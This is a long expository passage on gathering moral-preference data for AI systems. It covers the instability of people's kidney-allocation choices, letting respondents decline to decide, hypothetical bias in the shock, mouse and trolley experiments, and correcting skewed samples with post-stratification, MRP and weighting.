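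In trolley problems, people choose between acting and doing nothing. Many AI projects instead ask people to choose between two actions, and Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether those choices are more stable. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They judged 60 pairs of patients per session, including six pairs that were repeated in every session, and completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

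When one patient had a clear advantage, participants picked their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. In the controversial cases, they departed from it in about 10% to 14% of answers, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. In one of these cases, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain 20 years and could work longer hours afterwards, but had waited three years and was obese. Participants chose the first patient 52.9% of the time. Only five of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent in all six cases.

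Carelessness is unlikely to explain these departures. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they changed it less than 2% of the time. They also spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice. In the case just described, these took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. Departures were more common when a statistical model of the person's other choices rated the two patients about equally, which suggests that many of these decisions were close calls.

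Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. This small gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because each model in the same-person comparison was trained on a single session, while the models of different people used the answers from all their sessions. Even artificial respondents who followed a fixed rule produced single-session models that agreed only 88.6% of the time.

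*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found instability of a similar size in a larger study of 404 people who had completed at least three sessions of kidney choices. Depending on the case, the average participant changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced. These 404 were about a third of the people who had passed the attention checks, and those who dropped out may have been less consistent.

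The researchers then trained a small model on each person's choices and tested it on choices they had held back. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent one. Predictions for the least consistent group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

Some of this error is unavoidable. If an annotator departs from her usual answer 14% of the time, a model that knew her usual answer perfectly would still match only 86% of her labels. Survey percentages suffer as well. Suppose 70% of people would usually say yes about the hospital bed, and everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time. The expected share of yes answers is then

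0.70 × 0.86 + 0.30 × 0.14 = 64%

Random changes of mind pull the result towards 50%.

Some changes in people's answers follow a pattern. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, the more consistent participants tended to rely on fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A developer should probably prefer the early answers if they were tired and the later ones if they had worked out what they cared about, but cannot tell from the choices alone which explanation is right.

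### Letting people decline to decide

If many answers are close calls, some people may prefer not to choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups 15 cases about which patient should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, while the 62 in the other could also flip a coin. The second group chose the coin in 275 of its 930 answers, or 30%.

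Researchers who offer such an option can leave out the undecided answers or count each one as half a vote for each patient. The table shows the share of votes for the more popular patient under each method, across all 15 cases.

| How the votes were collected and counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---:|
| Participants had to choose | 83.4% |
| Coin flips allowed, then left out | 88.7% |
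| Coin flips allowed, then split equally | 77.3% |

Neither method reproduces the forced choices. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people in the forced-choice group who would have flipped a coin if allowed must have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time. They leaned towards one patient but did not want to act on that preference.

McElfresh and colleagues describe several possible reasons for such reluctance. The patients may seem equally deserving, neither may seem deserving enough, or each may be better in a different way. Some people also don't want to "play god" and would rather leave the decision to someone or something else. A hospital could reasonably respond to these reasons differently, for example by drawing lots between equally deserving patients but gathering more information when each has a different advantage.

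Language models seem much less reluctant to choose between patients. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave similar cases to nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models rarely chose to flip a coin when that was an option. Replacing the coin flip with options such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. Newer models may behave differently.

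When there was no coin, about 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of the models' answers. This comparison is less fair to the models, since asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people. Dickerson and colleagues defend it by arguing that a hospital would consult the same system repeatedly, so patients would never encounter the range of views among people.

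They also trained four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions. Before this training, none of the four ever chose to flip a coin. Afterwards they often did, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped. If people flip coins 30% of the time, a model that flipped at random would be wrong in about 70% of its flips, so the trained models may have done little better than chance. The task was also very difficult because the descriptions covered only the two patients and included nothing about the person answering.

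### A procedure for writing the questions

A project can deal with most of these problems in the questionnaire itself. For the hospital-bed survey, the steps might be as follows.

1. Interview 15 to 20 people before fixing the wording. Ask them to describe the situation in their own words and say what they think will happen to each patient. If they assume different things, add the missing fact.

2. Offer "treat both patients equally, for example by drawing lots" and "I can't decide" as separate options, because the first is a moral view and the second may not be. Mention the consequences in every option or in none. Publish the number of people who chose each one, so that later users can see the effect of leaving them out. To learn which way undecided people lean, ask them in a follow-up question and store that answer separately.

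3. Write two versions that describe the same decision, one about giving the bed and one about refusing it, and assign them to respondents at random. With 200 people per version, the difference between the two results has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points, small enough to reveal an effect as large as the drops in the *Nature* exchange. If the versions disagree, publish both results, since an average would hide the disagreement.

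4. Repeat a few cases, with the patients in a different order, both later in the same session and about a week afterwards. If 15% of 400 people change their answer, the standard error of that figure is only 1.8 points. The second session costs more and some people will not return, so budget for reminders and compare the first answers of those who came back with those of the people who did not.

5. After the verdict, ask for the main reason in an open question. When someone's answer to a repeated case has changed, show them both answers and ask why. A respondent who says that she misread the question has made an error, and the project can correct her first answer. If she says that she had thought more about the older patient's place in the queue, she has changed her mind, and the project should keep both answers with their dates.

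## Comparing what people say with what they do

Respondents who understand a dilemma, find their view among the options and give the same answer a week later may still act differently if the choice becomes real. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say about an imagined choice and what they do when the choice is real. Estimates of it are easy to misread because researchers ask several kinds of question and tend to call all the answers moral choices.

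A respondent who says that it is acceptable to give the last hospital bed to the younger of two patients has made a moral judgement. If the interviewer asks what she would do as the doctor, she predicts her own behaviour, and she may admit that she could not send the older patient away. In a simulation, with actors or a virtual-reality headset, she chooses under some pressure but knows that nobody will suffer. Only a real doctor with one bed and two patients makes a choice that leaves someone without a bed. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern for the greater good*, separated judgement from prediction by also asking 283 Americans whether they thought they could perform the act in real life. Most reference datasets contain only judgements.

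### Paying to spare a stranger pain

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people in Cambridge, England, £20 each and told them they could spend it to protect a stranger from electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, paying £1 cancelled the shock, paying less weakened it, and paying nothing left it at full strength. At the end, any remaining money was multiplied by a random factor of up to ten, so someone who never paid could end up with as much as £200. Participants met the stranger, felt a mild sample shock and then watched a video of the stranger's hand reacting. The stranger was actually working with the researchers, and the videos had been recorded earlier.

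Another 26 people read a short description of the experiment and said what they would do. On average they kept £1.53 of the imaginary £20. The people with real money kept £12.52, and every one of them kept something. In a separate survey, 74% of 88 people had predicted that participants would keep less when the shocks were real.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers asked the question. In the written version, participants said whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it at the other person's expense, while in the real version they could compromise in every round. Someone who would have paid 40p a round had no obvious way to say so in the written version. The published average and standard deviation for the imagined version almost exactly match what would result if two of the 26 people kept all £20 and the other 24 kept nothing.

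FeldmanHall and colleagues then tested three more detailed imagined versions on new groups. One was a longer text, and another took people through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the most realistic version, participants also met the stranger and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money with each added layer of detail, and the amount kept in the most realistic version was not significantly different from the amount kept when the money was real. That comparison involved groups of only 15 and 20 people, so it could have missed a difference of about £3. Even so, most of the original £11 gap had disappeared without any real stakes.

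A participant who thought the shocks were fake had little reason to pay. The researchers excluded four people who expressed serious doubts, and the 15 who believed most firmly in the shocks kept £11.75, close to the full group's figure. Discover magazine reports that 4 of 18 volunteers in a brain-scanning version of the task were sceptical and were also excluded. These checks depend on honest answers. FeldmanHall and colleagues argue that people who kept the money because they saw through the deception would have wanted to say so, to avoid looking callous. But someone who believed in the shocks and felt ashamed of keeping the money could have made the same claim, and excluding such people would make participants look kinder than they were.

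### Five mice or one

Participants in the Cambridge experiment could profit from someone else's pain, but trolley problems don't include that temptation. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) looked for hypothetical bias in a choice where the participant had nothing to gain. Students at Ghent University in Belgium came one at a time into a room with two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. When the countdown ended, no shock came and a second experimenter explained the deception.

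Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button. Of 83 others who read a description instead, 34% said they would not press it. With groups of this size, the 18-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points.

In both experiments, people were more willing to cause harm when they faced the situation than when they read about it. The harm earned the participant money in Cambridge but reduced the number of animals in pain in Ghent, so a developer cannot assume that people are simply more selfish in practice than they claim.

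The Ghent students had doubts too. In the debriefing, they reported having been 55% certain on average that no shocks would come, though hindsight may have raised that figure. Only 12 said they had been completely certain, and excluding the sceptics did not change the results. Students rated their discomfort at 5.3 out of 7 on average, so most took the experiment seriously. Still, it shows how people act when they think there is about an even chance that the animals are safe. They might act differently if they were sure the animals would be harmed.

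Bostyn and colleagues take the higher rate of pressing as a sign of real concern for the greater good. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a 2025 critique of research on moral reasoning, proposes the simpler explanation that the real setting may only have shifted the students' response bias, their general readiness to choose one option over the other. A countdown, a button and an experimenter waiting in the background could all have had this effect without changing anyone's moral views.

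### Whether answers predict what individuals do

Comparing groups can hide how many individuals would change their answers, as it can with changes of wording, so individual answers need a separate test. One to two weeks before the mouse dilemma, the Ghent students rated how appropriate it was to sacrifice someone in ten written trolley-style dilemmas. In the comparison group, each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds that a student would say they would press the button by 2.14. Among students who faced the cages, it multiplied the odds of actually pressing by 1.35, which was not statistically significant.

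That comparison is weaker than it looks. The published test statistics imply that the second figure could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes 2.14. In a published commentary, Evans and Brandt tested the difference between the two groups directly and found it was not statistically significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accept that their study could not settle whether the groups differed. They maintain that answers to written dilemmas did not meaningfully predict what students did, and they call for larger replications by other laboratories.

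Bostyn later led an experiment with human volunteers and real shocks. His essay *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* describes how participants answered written dilemmas and came to the laboratory two weeks later. There they could let two volunteers receive a painful shock, or walk up to a third volunteer, look that person in the eye and redirect the shock to them by pressing a button on their shoulder. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, the preprint on this work, reports two studies with 794 participants in total. Its abstract says the written answers "moderately predict" the real choices, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Even a very modest connection is stronger than the one found in the experiment with mice.

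The volunteers' sex had no significant effect on the choices. Bigman and Gray found a preference for saving women in forced choices, but it may be too weak to matter when the choice is between pain for one person and pain for two.

Participants in Bostyn's experiment watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Others gave reasons that few questionnaires would have listed, for example that the two people sitting together at least had each other. A hospital's AI system would also make the same kind of decision repeatedly. If people want it to consider who lost out last time, a dataset of isolated dilemmas will not show that preference.

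In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) used the loss of money instead of pain. He recruited 301 people online who had answered six ordinary trolley problems four to five years earlier, and gave each a $1 bonus. In 15 scenarios, participants chose whether to divert a trolley heading towards other participants' bonuses, with different numbers of bonuses on the two tracks. One randomly selected scenario would affect the actual bonuses, and the person who made the decision in it could not lose their own.

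People who had consistently minimised deaths in the earlier trolley problems were more likely to minimise lost bonuses. Those who had let more people die than necessary were also more likely to let more bonuses be lost than necessary, but that result is fragile because only about 14 of the 301 did so in the new task. The study suggests that imagined choices can help predict real ones several years later. It is less informative about serious harm, since losing a dollar is a minor disappointment.

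Dickinson's results on personality agree better with the mouse experiment. Traits such as sadism and psychopathy had predicted harmful choices in imagined dilemmas in his earlier data, but they did not predict more harmful choices about real bonuses. Likewise, psychopathy was associated with the Ghent students' questionnaire answers but not with what they did to the mice. Researchers who use imagined dilemmas to learn what sort of person would sacrifice others may therefore be learning mainly how different sorts of people answer questionnaires.

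Measurement error also limits how closely answers can match conduct. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of dilemma research, calls the evidence on prediction mixed, and the review partly blames studies that measured each person's judgement or behaviour only once. The usual correction formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. The ten dilemmas in the Ghent questionnaire had a reliability of 0.86. If a single press of the button had a reliability of 0.5, which is only a guess, even a perfect link between principle and conduct would have shown up as a correlation of about 0.66.

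### Simulated victims

Virtual reality lets researchers study choices about killing without hurting anyone. Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014) gave the same people dilemmas as text and in a virtual environment on a computer screen. Many who rejected sacrificing someone in the text version chose to do it in the simulation, although the difference depended on which version they saw first. Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) also found that people chose sacrifice more often in virtual dilemmas than in written judgements, in two studies with different kinds of participants. A later study led by the University of Plymouth and reported by Neuroscience News added a robotic device that simulated the physical action of harming someone, and found that psychopathic traits predicted how much force participants used.

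In these simulations, as in the mouse experiment, people were more willing to sacrifice when the dilemma was more lifelike. But everyone in a simulation knows that there is no victim, so real consequences cannot explain the change. As in the most realistic imagined version in Cambridge, being in the situation may matter more than whether the harm is real. The Ghent experiment cannot separate these two effects, because the students who faced real mice also had a far more vivid experience than those who read a paragraph. A third group that stood in front of the cages knowing the machine was off could have helped to separate them.

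Asking people to judge a case is also a different question from asking them to act in it. A participant may think that pushing someone is wrong, predict that she would do it in a panic, and then do it in a simulation, without any of her answers being false.

### Approving of a car and wanting to ride in it

Self-driving cars provide the best-known example of people endorsing a rule they would rather not live under. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) surveyed 1,928 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk in six studies. In one, 76% of 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

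Respondents in a third study imagined riding alone, with a colleague or with a family member, and rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. With a family member in the car, the median rating was 19 for a car that minimised casualties and 50 for one that protected its passengers, although respondents still tended to consider the sacrifice moral. Another group divided 100 points between different algorithms. They gave the self-sacrificing car a median of 50 points when rating morality, 50 when rating it as a car for other people and 33 when rating it as a car to buy.

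None of these respondents bought a car. The researchers compared two kinds of stated answer, a judgement about the right rule and a prediction about a purchase. The prediction may itself suffer from hypothetical bias. Real buyers might care more about price and never ask how the car handles such a rare event, or they might be even more protective of their children than they predicted.

The two answers are also consistent, because someone can sincerely prefer a world in which every car minimises casualties and still not want to own the only car that would sacrifice her. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each buyer is tempted to choose a protective car while benefiting from other people's self-sacrificing ones. Regulation is the usual remedy, but respondents opposed a law requiring the sacrifice and said such a law would make them less likely to buy a car.

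Suppose, using invented figures, that human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year, a full switch to self-driving cars would reduce that to 100, and adding a casualty-minimising rule would reduce it to 95. If 80% of drivers switch without the rule, there are 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 100 = 280 deaths. If the rule puts some buyers off and only 70% switch, there are 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 95, or about 367. The rule that most people consider more moral would then result in about 87 more deaths a year. A regulator would need to know how much the rule reduces sales, which a survey of moral judgements could not measure.

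### How economists reduce hypothetical bias

Economists have studied this problem for decades because they need to value things that have no market price, such as a clean river. They ask people what they would pay and, where possible, compare the answers with what similar people actually pay. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) collected 28 such studies and found that the median stated value was 1.35 times the real one. In the Cambridge experiment, people said they would give up £18.47 to prevent the shocks but gave up £7.48, a ratio of about 2.5, although the difference in question format probably inflated the ratio.

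One remedy is to make the question consequential. Carson and Groves (2007) argued that people have a reason to answer truthfully only if they care about an outcome and think their answer could affect it. Researchers can tell respondents that a government will use the results, or carry out one of their choices, picked at random, as Dickinson did. AI projects could readily do the first, since the answers they collect often affect a product. But this makes respondents more like voters than doctors, because they are helping to decide a policy that someone else will carry out. Researchers cannot use the second method for choices about who should live.

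Honesty scripts are a second method. Cummings and Taylor (1999) explained hypothetical bias to respondents before they voted on an imaginary donation, and their votes came close to those of people who would really have to pay. However, in an auction of sports cards, List (2001) found that a similar warning corrected the bids of ordinary collectors but not those of experienced dealers. Other researchers have asked people to sign an oath to tell the truth.

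A script that warns people about exaggeration in moral dilemmas has to specify the direction of the error. The Cambridge participants overstated how much they would protect someone, while the Ghent students understated how often they would redirect a shock, so a warning based on one experiment could make the answers worse in the other. Telling people to answer as they would really behave also replaces a judgement with a prediction, which is a mistake if the project wants to know what they think is right. An oath is safer because it does not suggest an answer, but it cannot help people who misjudge themselves.

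The third method, calibration, corrects the answers afterwards. Champ, Bishop and colleagues (1997) asked people how certain they were that they would donate to an environmental project at the Grand Canyon. When the researchers counted only the most certain as donors, the result was close to the amount that others actually gave. A project could easily add a certainty question to a moral survey, but it would also need data on some real choices to decide how certain an answer must be to count.

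Borrowing a correction from another experiment is risky. In Ghent, 66% of students said they would press the button and 84% did, so the odds of pressing were about 2.7 times as high in reality. If a developer applied that factor to a region where 70% of people said they would give the bed to the younger patient, the corrected figure would be 86%. But nothing suggests that doctors choosing between patients depart from their stated answers as students choosing between mice do.

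### Whether an AI system should follow judgement or conduct

People who favour conduct as evidence can point out that people can state a principle without acting on it. A respondent who says that she would give up £20 to spare a stranger pain has not had to weigh the money against anything, and she may just want to look good. People making real choices have to set priorities. They may also notice considerations that a short text leaves out, as Bostyn's participants did when they began to care about whose turn it was to suffer. A system that learned only from written judgements might apply rules that people abandon as soon as they see the consequences.

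Conduct can also reflect weakness or self-interest that people would reject on reflection. The Cambridge participants kept most of their £20, but they probably don't want a medical AI system to trade patients' pain for profit. A system that allocates hospital beds has no money of its own to protect, so it has no reason to copy choices people made to protect theirs. The company that owns the system may have money at stake, which is another reason not to use self-interested behaviour as the standard.

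The mouse experiment gives some support to this side. Students who had endorsed sacrifice in the questionnaire were not clearly more likely to press the button, but they doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable. Their stated views seem to have been a better standard for judging their decision than a prediction of it. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) similarly defended research on imagined dilemmas, arguing that few people ever face such choices but many judge those who do. Most people affected by an AI system are judging in the same way, since the system acts and they decide whether it acted well.

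Reflection from a distance can still be naive. Someone who condemns a doctor's decision may never have had to make a similar one, and may change her mind after seeing what the alternatives involve. Researchers could test this by asking participants, after a real or realistic choice, whether they stand by what they did and which answer they would want an AI system to use. If most people who kept the money wished they had paid, that would favour their earlier judgements, but the students who pressed the button might think their written refusal had been squeamish, which would favour their conduct.

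For now, it seems more reasonable to use people's considered judgements to decide what a system should do, and their conduct to predict how they will respond to it. Where the two differ widely, the developer should find out why before training on either, because a gap caused by greed calls for a different response from one caused by a badly described case.

### What a dataset of imagined choices can claim

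The studies comparing what people say with what they do also used narrow samples. The volunteers in Cambridge came from a research panel and the local postgraduate community, and those in Ghent were students earning course credit. One real-stakes experiment, by Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014), included people from outside Europe and North America by comparing British and Chinese participants. As Bostyn and Roets describe it, the participants' choices affected how many donated meals children received. The Chinese participants were less willing to sacrifice one for five and less likely to think it right. Colman, Gold and Pulford later pointed out, citing this work, that the mouse experiment was not the first to compare imagined and real trolley problems. Bostyn and Roets reply that taking away an extra meal on another continent, weeks later, differs from hurting a creature in the same room.

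A comparison of two nationalities cannot show how hypothetical bias varies around the world, and that variation matters when a project compares regions. In the hospital-bed example, 70% of people in the region and 50% elsewhere say yes. Suppose doctors in the region would actually give the bed to the younger patient 55% of the time, and doctors elsewhere 45%. Half of the apparent 20-point difference would then come from how people talk about such cases. Nobody could tell this from the survey, however well it sampled both places.

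A dataset of imagined choices can support a claim such as "68% of respondents called it acceptable to give the bed to the younger patient", but not the claim that 68% of doctors would do so or that 68% of patients would accept the result. Its makers should record whether each question asked for a judgement or a prediction, how much detail it included, and whether respondents believed their answers would have any effect. Asking both "Is this acceptable?" and "Would you do it?" adds only a few seconds per case. The two sets of answers should stay in separate columns, because a model trained on both together would learn a mixture of what people approve of and what they expect they would do.

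## Correcting a skewed sample by weighting

After the interviews, a project can correct some faults in its sample by counting some respondents' answers more heavily than others'. This weighting can make up for a surplus of one kind of respondent, such as the extra men in the hospital-bed survey, but it can't fix a slanted question.

The standard method is post-stratification, which reweights answers so that groups count in proportion to their share of the target population. It has four steps:

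1. Divide people into cells, which are groups that share one or more characteristics, such as women aged 30 to 44.
2. Find each cell's share of the target population, usually from a census.
3. Divide that figure by the cell's share of the sample. The result is the weight of each respondent in the cell.
4. Multiply every answer by the respondent's weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights.

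In the invented survey, with the region as the target population, the calculation looks like this:

| Cell | Share of region | Share of sample | Weight | Yes answers | Weighted yes answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Men | 50% | 70% | 0.71 | 182 | 130 |
| Women | 50% | 30% | 1.67 | 90 | 150 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 272 | 280 |

The weights add up to 400, so the new estimate is 280 / 400, or 70%, which matches the true figure for the region. But the true figure for everyone the AI system will serve is 52%, and 70% is further from it than the original 68%. A label such as "weighted to match the population" is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which population is meant.

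Weighting by region would not help, so researchers have to interview people elsewhere. Those people make up 90% of the target population and none of the sample, so step 3 would mean dividing 0.9 by zero.

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, propose a score that makes such gaps easy to see. If p_i is group i's share of the sample and q_i its share of the population, then

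index = 1 − ½ × Σ |p_i − q_i|

A perfect match scores 1. The invented survey scores 0.8 on sex but only 0.1 on region. Hadfield and Konya also scored seven rounds of Global Dialogues, an international survey about AI with roughly 1,000 participants per round. The rounds averaged 0.99 on gender and 0.60 on country, but only 0.34 on country, gender and age combined. A sample can look balanced on one characteristic and still lack, for example, older women from most of the world. Some of the shortfall in the combined score was unavoidable. 1,000 people cannot fill 2,699 combinations, so even ideal recruitment would have scored only about 0.79.

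### Reweighting the Moral Machine's American visitors

Awad and colleagues tried post-stratification on Moral Machine data from one country, the United States. They divided the American visitors who had completed the optional survey by age (six groups), sex (two), income (five) and education (five), which gives 300 cells. They took the population shares from 15 million records in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

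Visitors filled 280 of the cells. The team dropped the other 20, which held less than 4% of the census sample. Leaving them out could not change a percentage by more than four points, even if everyone in those cells disagreed with everyone else.

Apart from the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, the effects barely changed after reweighting.

The small change in the American results after weighting does not show that the visitors were representative. Weighting on a characteristic changes a result only if the characteristic is related to the answers. In the hospital-bed survey, reducing the share of men from 70% to 50% moved the estimate by 0.2 × 10, or two points, because men and women differed by ten points. About 70% of the Moral Machine's visitors were also men, but they were only about six points less likely than women to spare female characters. Balancing the sexes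 would raise the share of choices that spared women by about 0.2 × 6, or 1.2 points. The American results probably changed little because age, sex, income and education had little to do with how visitors answered. The change would have been just as small if visitors of every age and income had differed from the public in some way that nobody measured.

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that post-stratification relies on a strong assumption that the people who took part resemble those in the same cell who did not. If a cell has few respondents, their answers receive a large weight, even though the respondents may not be typical of the cell.

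### How much bias weighting removes from volunteer samples

When the true answers are known, researchers can measure how much bias remains after weighting. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, used more than 30,000 interviews with Americans who had volunteered for online surveys. They compared the results with 24 figures from high-quality government surveys, on subjects such as voting and technology use. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting and about 6 points after the best procedure they tried, so roughly 70% of the bias remained. The survey companies had already used demographic quotas, which left less for weighting to correct, so weighting might reduce error more on a site without quotas.

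The choice of characteristics mattered more than the choice of statistical method. Adding political characteristics, such as party and ideology, to the usual demographic ones cut the average error by a further 1.4 points. More complex methods never improved on the simplest one, raking, by more than 0.3 points. Raking adjusts the weights to match the population on one characteristic at a time, and repeats the cycle until all of them match. For questions about political engagement, demographic weighting removed only 2.9 points of an average error of 22.3. Adding the political characteristics increased the reduction to 11.7 points.

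For moral judgements, the equivalent characteristics are probably religion and political outlook. The Moral Machine's survey covered both, and religiosity was one of the two traits most closely related to visitors' choices, but the American correction did not include it. The census cannot supply population figures for either, because US government surveys do not measure religious affiliation or ideology. A project on moral judgements could do what Mercer and colleagues did, which was to take those figures from other large surveys and combine them with census data in an artificial population file.

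Developers can also weight annotators. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, simulated a population in which half the people readily call a tweet offensive and half do not. In one training set, each tweet had six labels from the tolerant half and three from the sensitive half. The weights were 0.75 for tolerant annotators and 1.5 for sensitive ones. Because the second weight is twice the first, the researchers duplicated every label from the sensitive annotators.

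A model trained on the adjusted data estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced set. Its yes-or-no verdicts were no more accurate than without the adjustment, and the method did not help overall on hate speech, which was rare in the data. The simulation could not test the main weakness of weighting, because its annotators were designed to be typical of their half of the population. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which applies weights to preference comparisons between chatbot replies, warns that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

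### Combining countries

Reweighting people within a country does not settle how much each country should count in a worldwide figure. Awad and colleagues discuss three options and consider each justifiable but open to criticism.

There are at least three ways to combine answers from different countries. The first is to leave the answers unweighted, so that countries with more respondents count for more. This assumes that the mix of respondents matches the population of interest, such as people likely to adopt self-driving cars early. The second is to give every country the same weight. This assumes that each country's respondents represent their compatriots, and it gives Luxembourg as much influence as China. The third is to weight countries by population, which also assumes that respondents represent their compatriots and lets a few very large countries dominate.

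The choice can reverse a majority. Suppose three invented countries answer the hospital-bed question as follows:

| Country | Respondents | Population | Share saying yes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 6,000 | 10 million | 70% |
| B | 3,000 | 20 million | 50% |
| C | 1,000 | 170 million | 40% |

Without weighting, the 10,000 answers give 0.6 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 40, or 61% in favour. Weighting the three countries equally gives 53%. Weighting the same answers by population gives 0.05 × 70 + 0.10 × 50 + 0.85 × 40, or 42.5%, so the majority is now against.

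Weighting by population best suits a system that will serve everyone in these countries. If people in country A will use it far more than people in the others, and the developer wants to represent users, weighting by expected number of users would be better. Weighting countries equally suits a claim about countries, such as how opinion varies among the members of an international body. Hadfield and Konya treat "one person, one unit" as a reasonable default for research that claims to capture global perspectives, but note that it is a normative choice.

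### Estimating thin cells

Post-stratification works badly when cells contain few people. If a cell has one respondent and she says yes, its estimate is 100%. Merging cells avoids this but hides differences between the people in them.

Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) addresses this problem. First, a statistical model estimates how the answer varies with each characteristic, such as age, sex and education. By adding these effects together, the model can predict the answer for any combination of characteristics, including one with hardly any respondents. Researchers then average the predictions, weighting each combination by its share of the population.

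The model is "multilevel" because it estimates each group partly from the group's own answers and partly from everyone else's. Suppose only five people over 75 answer the hospital-bed question and all say yes, while the average across age groups is 65%. A simplified model might treat that average as worth 15 respondents. Its estimate for the over-75s would then be

(5 × 100% + 15 × 65%) / 20 = 74%

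With 500 respondents over 75, the estimate for that age group would depend almost entirely on their own answers. A real model estimates from the data how far to pull small groups towards the average, and pulls them less if the groups clearly differ. Statisticians call using other groups' data in this way "borrowing strength".

The best-known success of weighting is *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, in which Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analysed a poll on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign. Men made up 93% of its 345,858 respondents but 47% of voters, and people under 30 provided 65% of the data but made up 19% of voters. The unweighted answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

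The researchers divided the electorate into 176,256 cells, with about two respondents per cell. On the day before the election, their MRP estimate of Barack Obama's support was within 0.6 points of the result. For women aged 65 and over, who were not the platform's main users, the estimate was 49.5%, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll.

The respondents had also reported their party, their ideology and how they voted in 2008. Past votes predict future votes very well, and an exit poll of 101,638 people gave the size of each cell. For the hospital bed question, nobody has a count of how the public answered a similar question four years earlier. Wang and colleagues also published after the election, although they used only population figures available before it.

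Weighting can fail to correct a skewed sample. Hanretty (2024), in *2024 general election MRP model post-mortem*, examines his own forecast of the 2024 British general election for the polling company Survation. It gave Labour 40.7% of the vote, with a range of 38% to 43%, and 470 seats. Labour won 34.7% and 411 seats, both below the forecast ranges. When Hanretty reweighted the data to match the parties' true national vote shares, the model predicted about 406 Labour seats. It had translated national support into seats fairly well, but had not corrected a sample that was too favourable to Labour.

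At least one MRP forecast did well that night. YouGov (2024) reports that its model called 92% of seats correctly and that every party's result fell within its forecast range. But only the election result could show which forecast was better. In a reply published by Gelman (2013), the political scientists Matt Buttice and Ben Highton describe the same difficulty with estimates of opinion in US states. They had found that MRP's performance on national samples of about 1,500 people varied widely, and that its quality was hard to judge without knowing the true values. Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, add that the estimates can be biased if the model misses some structure in the population.

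For moral judgements, an MRP estimate has to be checked against a probability sample, but the sample can be small. With 200 randomly selected people, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a ten-point error in the estimate.

MRP also takes more work than raking because it needs a separate model for every question and population figures for every combination of characteristics, while raking needs only the totals for each characteristic. Pew Research Center's *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* found that the two methods reduced bias equally well in four national estimates. Among Hispanic Americans, however, MRP removed 12 points more bias from the estimated share who had voted in 2012. Raking is a reasonable choice for estimating only an overall percentage, but there is more reason to try MRP when reporting the views of minorities.

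### What uneven weights cost

Weighting reduces precision, because the estimate comes to depend heavily on a few respondents. The usual measure is another design effect, named after the statistician Leslie Kish. *weightflow* (2026), a paper on survey software, gives it as

design effect = n × Σw² / (Σw)²

where w is each respondent's weight. As with interviewers, the effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. Balancing the sexes in the invented survey produces a design effect of 1.19, so the 400 interviews are worth about 336, and the standard error rises only from 2.3 to 2.5 points.

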